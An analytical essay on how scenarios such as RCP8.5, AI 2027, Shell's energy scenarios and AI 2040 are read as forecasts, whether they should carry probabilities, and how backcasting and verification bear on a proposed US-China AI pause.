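Climate research offers the clearest case of experts making this mistake at scale. Around 2011, researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gases so that climate modellers could work from the same inputs. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches in 2100. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of futures without climate policy. It was useful as an exploratory scenario because strong heating makes a climate model's response easier to see. But many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the future to expect if governments did nothing new.

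In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to labelling the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario required roughly a fivefold rise in coal use by the end of the century, which they considered increasingly implausible. They put warming under current policies at about 3°C by 2100, against nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They thought overstating the likely outcome could lead to poor planning, and to defeatism because emissions cuts look harder when people measure them from a baseline that is too high.

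Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the RCP8.5 pathway, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the agreement depended heavily on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway. Part of this dispute is about dates. A pathway can be a fair approximation for the 2040s and a bad one for 2100, and the phrase "business as usual" covers both periods.

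The highest scenario for the next round of international climate modelling is lower than in the previous round. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) write that the emissions in the successor to RCP8.5 have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. They keep a high scenario, but one that they still consider possible. Other people were wrong to claim that RCP8.5 showed where the world was heading, but it wasn't a failed forecast, because its designers hadn't offered it as one. Whether attaching probabilities to the original pathways would have prevented this mistake is disputed.

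An engineer can still reasonably ask whether a sea wall would survive RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario. But if someone else reports the resulting damage as the expected cost of climate change without mentioning the scenario, readers may have no way of knowing that the estimate depends on it.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Readers of *AI 2027* were right to look for predictions in it. But many seem to have mistaken its authors' most likely year for a firm date, even though the authors' median estimates were later.

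Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, anticipated this problem soon after publication. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a MIRI post that gives Harms's own views and not the institute's, Harms noted that forecasts on two public prediction sites had the same shape, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a midpoint in 2031. Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished that the authors had put their warning about this somewhere more visible than a few out-of-the-way places, such as the first footnote. The authors moved the caveat into the introduction of *AI 2027* in November 2025, seven months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings".

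One reason AI progress in the story is fast even by its authors' standards is that they wrote it by asking at each point what was most likely to happen next, which leaves out surprises. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, although it has about an even chance of happening at least once over two years. Harms argued that such events, such as a war over Taiwan, can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Adding one would make the story feel more realistic, but that particular event would probably not occur. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team should perhaps have included more of them, though this would have given critics an easy target.

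The other reason is that Kokotajlo's median moved later while the team was writing. Lifland explained that shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so the team left the dates roughly where they were. Readers could not have learned this from the text.

Press coverage then treated the date as something that could be postponed. In January 2026 the Guardian reported on the team's later estimates under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", although "delays" suits a schedule better than a forecast. Kokotajlo had said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the new estimates put fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. A reader who believed the team had firmly expected 2027 would have thought the change was much larger than it was. By Kokotajlo's Senate testimony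 in September 2026, the estimates had moved earlier again.

The misreading can hurt critics as well as authors. A critic who declares *AI 2027* refuted because superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 will be overlooking that most of its authors already thought it probably wouldn't arrive by then. But if the 2030s pass without anything like the AI in the story, the distinction between mode and median won't excuse the miss, because the authors' medians will have been wrong too.

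A reader who accepts that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation could still wrongly conclude from it that slowing down for a few months would probably be enough. Harms complained that the ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles" and said the authors should flag it as an exercise in hope. Lifland agrees that humanity gets lucky in that ending, since the company gains only a few months and can't be confident that its fixes have worked. The team tried for a while to write a version in which making the AI safe took much longer, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

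### Do disclaimers work?

All four AI projects in the previous section state somewhere what their scenarios are for, but experiments with stories give some reason to doubt that a statement at the front has much effect once people are reading.

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) found that the more absorbed readers were in a story, the more their beliefs about the world agreed with it. Telling them that the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed they became or what they believed afterwards. "This is a scenario, not a prediction" is a similar label, except that a scenario's author does want readers to take some of it seriously.

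Explaining the error might do more than naming it. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people would rather bet on a particular run of six dice rolls than on a run of five contained within it, although the shorter run must come up whenever the longer one does. When they gave 88 new students this argument alongside a mistaken one, 76 percent endorsed the correct one. A similar explanation was much less effective for the Linda problem. Dice make it obvious that one outcome contains another, but Linda is a character people can picture. A scenario with spies, presidents and a treacherous AI is surely closer to Linda, so explaining the error may help its readers less.

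How a tool presents the future can change what people choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using either a "Scenario" or a "Forecast" version of a decision tool. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with the scenario version more often chose strategies that held up across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readers to treat a scenario as a test, but the two versions differed throughout, which is a much bigger change than adding a sentence to a report's foreword.

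The most specific evidence about warnings comes from Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio's *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006). Students read short stories that contained some false facts, then gave some of those false facts as answers on a later general knowledge test. Warning them that the stories contained errors did not reduce this. Nor did freeing up their attention for spotting mistakes by making the stories easier to read. In the third experiment, students had to press a key each time they noticed an error while reading. This reduced their reliance on the false facts but did not eliminate it.

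The students in Marsh and Fazio's study could in principle have known that the claims were wrong, but readers can't know that about an event in 2029. If anything, this makes the job harder for a scenario's readers, who can't identify the assumed steps unless the author marks them.

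## Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

Scenario writers could stop readers guessing how likely a scenario is by stating its probability. Many professional scenario planners would object. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a way to improve decisions without trying to predict the future. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise says that scenario planning at the oil company Shell "has never really been about predicting the future". Shell's early planners did distrust forecasts, but they were more willing to judge likelihood than this suggests.

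### How Shell planned for an oil shock

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, described its early failures in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). In France, his team combined two obvious unknowns, how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would open up the oil market. The four resulting scenarios pointed to simplistic strategies that contradicted one another. Four worldwide scenarios in 1971 also failed. Shell's executives often risked millions of dollars on drilling, but they could use geology to judge those risks, and the scenarios gave them no comparable basis for judgment. Wack thought many companies give up on scenarios at this point.

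The method began to work once it separated what was still uncertain from what had, in effect, already happened. Wack called the second group predetermined elements, meaning events that have occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the river will rise sharply at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later.

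Shell's planners looked for the equivalent in the oil market by working out what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend if it pumped as much as the oil companies hoped. Iran could spend the money, but the planners expected its reserves to start shrinking within about five years, after which it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. No country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend the proceeds. The rich countries needed more imported oil every year, and Japan's demand was growing by about 20 percent a year. The planners concluded that producers would hold oil back and that prices would rise sharply.

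Critical uncertainties are the important questions that remain once planners have identified the predetermined elements. Shell's planners did not know when the shock would come, how high prices would go or how governments and companies would react. Planners then write a few stories that answer these questions differently. In September 1972 Wack's team presented six, in two families. In the A family, an oil shortage arrived around 1975, and the stories differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody found a solution. In the B family there was somehow enough oil, as many Shell managers assumed there would be.

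The team wrote the B stories partly to show how much would have to go right. The "three miracles" story depended on enormous discoveries, producers willing to drain their reserves for money that inflation would erode, and no war or accident that required spare supply. Wack later judged that six stories had been far too many.

The next step is to test decisions against each story. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their existing strategies against two of the A stories, with one B story as a check. In 1973 the planners added "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to let managers see how much they would regret preparing too early. Those delays were the typical times to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay off its cost.

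Finally, planners watch for signs of which story is unfolding. One B story relied on ten years of slow growth, and Wack's team dropped it once the industrial economies had recovered from the 1971 recession. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) calls this use of scenarios an early warning system.

When Arab producers imposed their oil embargo in October 1973, Shell was better prepared than it would have been without its scenarios, though Wack admitted that no more than a third of its critical decision centres were acting on them in the months after the 1972 presentation. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, report that later scenarios, though perhaps less farsighted, had far more impact because senior leaders owned them.

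Most of this history comes from people who worked for Shell. Cornelius, then the company's chief economist, and his co-authors count the oil price fall of the mid-1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union among the later successes. They say the planners underestimated developments such as China's rise and the new scale of terrorism, but they doubt that ordinary forecasting would have done better. That is hard to judge because a company that publishes several contrasting scenarios every three years will sometimes describe what happens.

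### What Wack was objecting to

Wack objected that single forecasts are often right, because tomorrow usually resembles today, so people come to rely on them, and then they fail when the world changes. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was for the American economy to grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

This is a good argument against planning around one number, but a weak one against probabilities. A forecaster who had given a recession a 25 percent chance would have warned clients about it. Wack himself judged likelihoods throughout. He called the A family the most likely outcome, and by 1973 he regarded the shock as certain, with only its timing and size still open. To explain why the "three miracles" were hopeless, he cited Shell's exploration staff, who saw a 30 percent chance of finding enough oil in each region but only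 a very small chance of finding it in all of them. With three regions and independent results, that chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 percent.

Shell's success with the oil shock is poor evidence for leaving probabilities out of scenarios, because its planners told managers which family of scenarios to believe. Their warning would have been much weaker if they had presented six futures without saying which to worry about.

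An AI planner could follow Wack's steps and still give odds. Data centres already being built are something like rain upstream, because they largely determine how much computing power will be available in the next year or two. Whether two governments will agree to pause training in 2029 is a critical uncertainty. The planner could write a story for each answer and say roughly how likely each is.

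### Forty emissions scenarios without odds

Climate scientists argued openly about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* set out 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the twenty-first century. It gave them no probabilities, called none of them a best guess and said they were not policy recommendations. It also warned readers not to assume that a level of emissions was more likely because more scenarios fell near it.

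The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature* the following May, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is (Schneider 2001). Nebojša Nakićenović, who had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in July with his colleague Arnulf Grübler. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wanted researchers to study all potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one (Grubler and Nakicenovic 2001).

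The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) later summarised the two positions. Schneider and others thought decision-makers would inevitably assign probabilities themselves, without the techniques experts use to control known biases in judgement. Grübler, Nakićenović and others replied that climate change involves "deep uncertainty", in which the models, the values that go into them and the interactions between them are unknown or contested. Probabilities drawn from experts could then misrepresent how uncertain the future is.

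Schneider was right that users would assign their own probabilities. In July 2001, researchers who needed a probability range for future warming assumed that 35 of the IPCC's scenarios were all equally likely. Under equal weighting, the probability of each kind of future depends on how many versions of it somebody happened to write. Adding three more coal-heavy scenarios would have raised the estimated chance of severe warming without any new evidence about coal.

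His opponents were right that any odds would rest on somebody's judgement. According to the IPCC's 2007 assessment, every method of deriving them involves subjective weighting. But rough odds can still be useful. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions in the main climate scenarios with probabilistic simulations from four models of the energy system and economy. It finds that the highest scenario, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely for the second half of the century. A label such as "unlikely after 2050" avoids false precision, and putting one on RCP8.5 might have discouraged people from calling it business as usual.

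The IPCC declined to give odds, but its views about likelihood still shaped its set of scenarios. It excluded outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, presumably in part because they seemed improbable. That exclusion was a small forecast, like the ones the Centre for Future Generations made when it discarded combinations, and stating the odds would at least have let others dispute it.

Users also need probabilities when different scenarios call for different strategies. Cornelius and colleagues point out that no single strategy can perform best in every scenario, so a company needs some rule for choosing, such as betting on the most probable scenario or preserving flexibility. The first rule requires probabilities, and so does the second, because flexibility costs money and how much to pay for it depends on how likely the company is to need it. The management magazine strategy+business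 reports that most companies that create scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them, and the lack of a rule for choosing may be one reason.

### When the future depends on the reader

Probabilities are least useful to people who control the outcome. If an adviser tells a government that there is a 20 percent chance it will propose an AI pause, the government learns what the adviser expects it to do, but not whether it should. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of forecasts in general, that a 20 percent chance of some event doesn't show whether a given action would change that chance.

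Publishing odds can also affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the steady improvement of computer chips that the industry adopted as a timetable. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Similarly, a widely quoted 5 percent chance of a treaty on AI might persuade diplomats not to pursue one.

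This argument is strong, but conditional probabilities address much of it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic decisions. A government considering a pause could then compare the chance of superintelligence by 2035 with and without one. Readers who have no say in that decision, such as hospitals, would still want to know how likely a pause is.

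Another worry is that readers will prepare only for the scenario with the highest probability. The fishery experiment by Gong and colleagues gives this worry some support, since users of the forecast tool chose robust strategies less often. But leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from planning for the future they already expect.

Leaders can plan for the future they think likely even when nobody has given them probabilities. Chermack and colleagues describe how this happened at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had long planned around the current president's preferred destination. In 2005 its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, so at a retreat in 2006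 they replaced the team's scenarios with their own, which preserved the centre's traditional role. Private spacecraft have carried NASA astronauts since 2020. The team's work was still useful, because the idea of linking partners gradually caught on and led to new alliances.

### Plausible instead of probable

Planners who avoid assigning probabilities usually ask that scenarios be plausible instead. Plausibility is closer to a yes-or-no test of whether a story is coherent and could happen. Probability comes in degrees, and the probabilities of competing futures must add up to 100 percent. Any number of futures can be plausible at once, so a planner can add one without making the others less plausible. This helps when the goal is to widen a manager's view.

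Plausibility is too loose a standard when somebody has to choose, because a future with a 40 percent chance and one with a 1 percent chance can both meet it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. A loose standard is open to abuse as well. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that tested themselves against climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or used the results, and their temperature projections varied widely, so a company could pick a mild future and report that its plans had survived.

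Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) contains three stories, all set in a world that uses AI. In Surge, AI sets off a new wave of economic growth, which raises energy demand. Wood (2025), in slides of the same title for Shell, adds that governments in Surge compromise on hardware and data security because the economic benefits meet more immediate needs. In Archipelagos, worries about borders, trade and resources hold technology back. Shell calls both stories exploratory and says it built them from plausible assumptions.

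Horizon, the third story, is normative. Shell's planners started from a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and 1.5°C of warming by the end of the century, then worked out what reaching it would take. They based their assumptions on what Shell believes is technically possible and "not necessarily plausible". Cornelius and colleagues wrote in 2005 that scenarios were not "projections, predictions, or preferences", but Horizon starts from a goal that many governments have said they prefer, although Shell says that none of the three stories is its own strategy.

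Shell labels this difference clearly, but it is easy to miss when the three stories appear side by side. Shell (2026) described Horizon as the "normative middle case" for economic growth, at 2.5 to 3 percent a year for the rest of the decade. People who are used to high, middle and low cases tend to take the middle one as the best guess, but Horizon is the only one of the three whose energy assumptions Shell does not present as plausible.

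Shell also draws predictions from its scenarios while denying that the scenarios are predictions. Its cautionary note says they stretch managers to consider events that may be only remotely possible. Yet Shell says in its key messages for 2025 that energy emissions are "likely" to peak within a decade and that oil demand is likely to grow by 3 to 5 million barrels a day into the early 2030s. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) repeats the claim about emissions and also says the world is likely to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions at some uncertain date. Three scenarios can't establish that something is likely, even if it happens in all of them. Shell's experts may have good grounds for these claims, but that would make the claims forecasts, and "likely" could mean anything from 55 to 95 percent.

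### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues apply the planners' approach to AI. They find that forecasts of AGI have moved earlier across several methods, but consider predictions of particular years unreliable. People with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments not to wait for agreement on the odds. They say planners should look for scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation", just as planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they think it unlikely.

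A government doesn't need to know when AGI will arrive before it hires people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be worthwhile whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems. They also argue that preparing for harder scenarios often yields tools that work in easier ones.

The advice is less useful for deciding which scenarios to develop. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue at some rate, and they don't develop a scenario of long stagnation, although they consider one possible. That may be a reasonable use of limited space, but planners who follow the advice will have to make similar choices, and they need at least a rough view of the odds to choose well.

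It also fails when the right action depends on the date. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it is further away. For security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. But "plausible" must imply some minimum probability, since otherwise their advice would always be to prepare for powerful AI next month.

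The timing of preparations raises the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they describe won't be ready if AGI arrives within the one to four years that some AI company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and put quick actions first. But with a limited budget, favouring quick actions over slow ones, such as retraining programmes that take years to set up, is a bet on short timelines.

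Watching for early signs may not help much either. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reassess their assumptions when AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research. But they are wary of automatic tripwires, noting that AI has already passed remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

Unsettled odds matter most when deciding how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues recognise that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending, and that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Suppose a preparation would avert $1 billion of harm if a scenario came true. If it costs $10 million, it is worth buying, on average, whenever the scenario's chance is above 1 percent. An official who puts that chance at 5 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent should both buy it,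 so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the preparation costs $300 million, the threshold rises to 30 percent, and they can't agree on whether to buy it without arguing about the odds.

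## What must a recommended future show about the road to it?

Shell's planners built the Horizon scenario by backcasting, which means they started from its climate targets and worked backward to the present. Anyone who recommends a future has to do something similar, because a description of a good 2040 is useless if nobody can reach it from here.

### Working backwards

The energy researcher John Robinson named backcasting in *Energy backcasting* (1982), building on Amory Lovins's studies of "soft energy paths" in the 1970s. The idea was to set policy goals first and then work out how a country could meet them. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed using it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead and called it a "recipe for people who hate to predict".

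Suppose a country wants almost no petrol cars on its roads by 2050. The analyst first describes that end state in detail, including how much electricity the new cars use and what has replaced the petrol tax, and then works back from it. If cars last about fifteen years, sales of new petrol cars must end around 2035. Chargers and factories must be ready by then, so builders need permits by about 2030. The analyst checks whether each step is feasible, for example whether the grid can carry the load. If a step isn't feasible, the analyst changes the route, the date or the goal and starts again. Finally, the analyst names who must act: the ministry that bans the sales, the car makers that refit their factories and the grid companies that lay the cables.

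Robinson was concerned with whether a desirable future is attainable and what policies it would take, not with how likely it is. A country could have a sound backcast for ending petrol car sales and still be selling petrol cars in 2045. If a forecast needs five surprising events, the forecaster has probably made a mistake, but a backcast that needs them can still be sound and can show how hard the goal is to reach.

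Forecasting methods can easily miss such futures. Mander et al. (2008), reviewing British energy scenarios, distinguish backcasts from "prospective" scenarios, which extend several key drivers into the future. Citing Karl Dreborg's 1996 work on backcasting and others, they argue that problems such as climate change require society to move away from its long-term trends. Extending those trends won't show how to do that. Nor will it show people who think the AI race is itself the problem how to move away from the race.

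Backcasting has its own weakness, because each step is in the story only to make a later step possible. The 2050 goal requires car makers to stop selling petrol cars in 2035, but it doesn't give them a reason to stop. So after working back from the goal, the author has to go through the story from the beginning and ask why the people involved would take each step, given only what has happened so far.

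### The International Energy Agency's roadmap

The best-known institutional backcast is probably *Net Zero by 2050*, published in 2021 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy. AI Futures Project links to it as a precedent for *AI 2040*. The IEA required its scenario to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions from energy by 2050, in line with an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and to give everyone access to modern energy by 2030. It also ruled out offsets from outside the energy sector. From these conditions it derived more than 400 milestones, including an end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035 and net-zero electricity worldwide by 2040.

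The roadmap's most famous milestone was that the world would need no new oil and gas fields beyond those companies had already committed to. This holds only if demand for oil and gas falls as fast as the roadmap requires. It was not a prediction that companies would stop approving new fields, so a company that approves one hasn't proved the agency wrong.

The IEA calls the scenario normative and presents it as one possible pathway. It has published the scenario alongside others based on governments' existing policies and pledges, so readers can measure the gap between where the world is heading and where the target requires it to be. *AI 2040* has no comparison scenario in the same detail.

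The agency also disclosed how much of its pathway depended on unfinished technology. In the 2021 version, almost half of the emissions cuts in 2050 came from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. In the 2023 update, this share fell to about 35 percent. But warming in the update also temporarily exceeded 1.5°C, partly because emissions had kept rising since the first version. A backcast with a fixed date needs redoing every few years, because each year of delay leaves less time for the remaining work.

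### A pause that nobody could check

The AI Futures Project ran into the same kind of dependence while drafting *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the team recounts noticing that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its promises, and that much of this technology did not exist. The team therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, earlier in the story.

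The technology is hard to do without because the same chips can run a finished model for customers, which the pause allows, and train a new one, which it doesn't. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that limiting the bandwidth between chips could make a data centre extremely inefficient for training. In the published scenario, according to Hamamoto, the declarations and inspections in the first year of the deal are crude but easy to check. Both countries also fit devices in each other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training there.

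Those devices have to work by 2029. Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the technology would take one to two years to get ready, so serious work would have to start in 2027 or 2028. In the story, AI doesn't dominate an American election until 2028, so somebody would have to fund much of the work before politicians were under much pressure to care about it. Someone who read only the 2029 chapter wouldn't notice this deadline.

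Some groups have started building and testing verification technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system that the engineering firm is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would prototype and deploy verification technology. IFP's proposal names who must act, which is the last stage of a backcast.

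Whether the work can be done in time is disputed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists core work, such as physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario moves from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years. Alexander's estimate of one to two years may still be right for how long the work would take with enough money and engineers, but it can't be used to date the devices' arrival, because nobody has yet committed the money for a crash programme. In November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

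Since publication, Kokotajlo has pointed out another gap in *AI 2040*. He told Lawfare that it might be a mistake that almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He thought that, realistically, serious domestic regulation should come first, because Americans want it regardless of what China does, it might be easier to achieve, and China would be more likely to agree to rules that America had already started to follow. The deal requires this earlier step, which the scenario leaves out, and the team would have been more likely to notice the omission if they had read the story forwards as a Chinese negotiator would. The team published some tentative proposals for domestic regulation that same month, according to Hamamoto.

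### Keeping the agreement alive until 2040

Reaching an agreement in 2029 is only part of the road, because Plan A needs the agreement to last eleven years. Alexander gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Arms control treaties decay. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also improve, so people could eventually train a dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. The team also calculates that if China had hidden 1.5 percent of its computing power, it would need somewhat more than a decade to turn this into a decisive advantage. The pause must therefore be long enough for researchers to learn how to make AI safe, but short enough for the agreement to survive.

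In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long a pause could hold. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind, which at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch up. The leader has roughly that long to notice that the follower is cheating and respond.

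The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The second assumption is close to Kokotajlo's rough guess that ten times the computing power would make research about three times faster. After two years of pausing, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months instead of twelve. With less warning, each side needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the burden of monitoring outweighs what a country gains from the pause.

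In Gan's example this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the warning time falls below 6.89 months. If each country also commits to safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts lasts 60 months, from 2035 to 2040.

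These figures don't show that Plan A would fail. Gan chose the countries' gains and costs for illustration, and governments that restricted chip production would slow AI development. But the figures do raise specific questions for Plan A. Whether monitoring is cheap matters a great deal, and the scenario's happy ending can't settle it. Gan also finds that agreements between equals are more fragile, holding only if a cheat would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A deliberately lets companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so it needs to specify how large a lead would be decisive.

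Plan A does have a safeguard, a threat to destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was a fail-safe the plan could do without, at greater risk. If the safeguard worked, it would remove the extra computing power that shortens the warning time, but if it failed, the pause would have made the eventual race faster.

### Conditioning on success

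Lifland told AXRP that, for the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the team wanted to know what the future looks like "if we condition on success", meaning that humans stay in control. Like backcasting, this method starts from the outcome, but it gives a different kind of answer.

In this example with invented figures, there are only two routes to success. The leading AI company has a 30 percent chance of slowing down for three months, and a three-month slowdown makes AI safe 20 percent of the time. Governments have a 2 percent chance of arranging a ten-year slowdown, which works 80 percent of the time. The short route succeeds in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent of all futures, and the long route in 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6 percent.

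P(short slowdown | success) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.016) = 0.79

P(success | short slowdown) = 0.20

An author who conditions on success will write about the short slowdown, because it accounts for nearly four in five successful futures. That share is so high only because people are much more likely to try the short slowdown. The long one is four times as likely to work, so a government that can choose should prefer it. The slowdown ending relies on luck because the most likely successes do. It can therefore be an honest answer to the team's question and still be a poor guide to what anyone should do.

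The team was uncomfortable with this, but could not find a version with a longer slowdown that seemed realistic. Lifland considered the attempt valuable, and *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls this kind of failure a big red flag for a policy.

The failure is evidence that a long slowdown is hard to reach from the situation at the story's branch, where China has stolen a model and is only months behind, and a dangerous AI is already running inside the company. The strength of this evidence depends on who looked for a route and how hard they looked. A few forecasters who spend some weeks on the problem may miss a route that a diplomat would see. The team also judged what "seemed realistic" using the same views about governments that went into the rest of the story. So the failure doesn't show that a long slowdown is impossible, much less that a short one would be enough.

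The same team later wrote a long slowdown in *AI 2040*. The two governments make their deal in 2029, before AI has automated AI research, instead of scrambling after it has. This suggests that the starting point was a large part of the problem, and that a long slowdown should be arranged early. But *AI 2040* also assumes that America acts wisely, whereas *AI 2027* tried to have everyone behave realistically, so we can't tell from the two scenarios how much of the improvement came from starting earlier and how much from having a better government.

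### Possible is not the same as likely

A plan is technically possible if people could carry it out with tools they have or could build in time, assuming everyone involved wanted to. It is politically possible if actual governments, companies and voters would have reasons to make some sequence of decisions that leads to it. It is likely only if they will probably make those decisions. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and a detailed scenario can seem to establish all three when it has argued mainly for the first.

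Counting chips is a mostly technical problem, and Plan A has a good answer to much of it. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres are very hard to hide. Friedman complains that Plan A then treats politics as a disturbance to the technical scheme. Plan A offers China access to the best algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Those terms might persuade Beijing to accept the deal but lead Washington to reject it. Beijing would see a deal that kept America's lead as containment. Inspectors could confirm that China was complying without knowing whether both countries still wanted the deal.

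The scenario doesn't test this objection, because it assumes the American half of the answer. Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy depends on. This argument seems right about political possibility, but it is less damaging to the rest of the plan. An author can reasonably ask what would follow if a government were willing, as long as nobody takes the result as evidence that one will be.

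Technology and politics are also less separate than Friedman's criticism implies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it, and that research now could reduce the costs and security worries that put governments off. A president who knows that inspectors can catch cheating has more options, which is a good reason to fund the crash programme before anyone knows whether there will be a deal. Other things also change what is politically possible. By September 2026, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

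In its launch post, the AI Futures Project claims only that its plan is "plausible enough to aim for", not that it is likely. Even if governments adopted the plan, they might not keep to it. Friedman reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, and the story depends on it lasting eleven.

Friedman would prefer a scenario that began with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, backed by domestic laws that would outlast a change of leader. Plan A would then be a possible distant endpoint. Each stage could be worth having even if the next one never came, which isn't true of every stage in Plan A. For example, building far more data centres during the deal leaves the world worse off if the deal then fails and nobody destroys them.

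## What can a stress test or a wargame establish?

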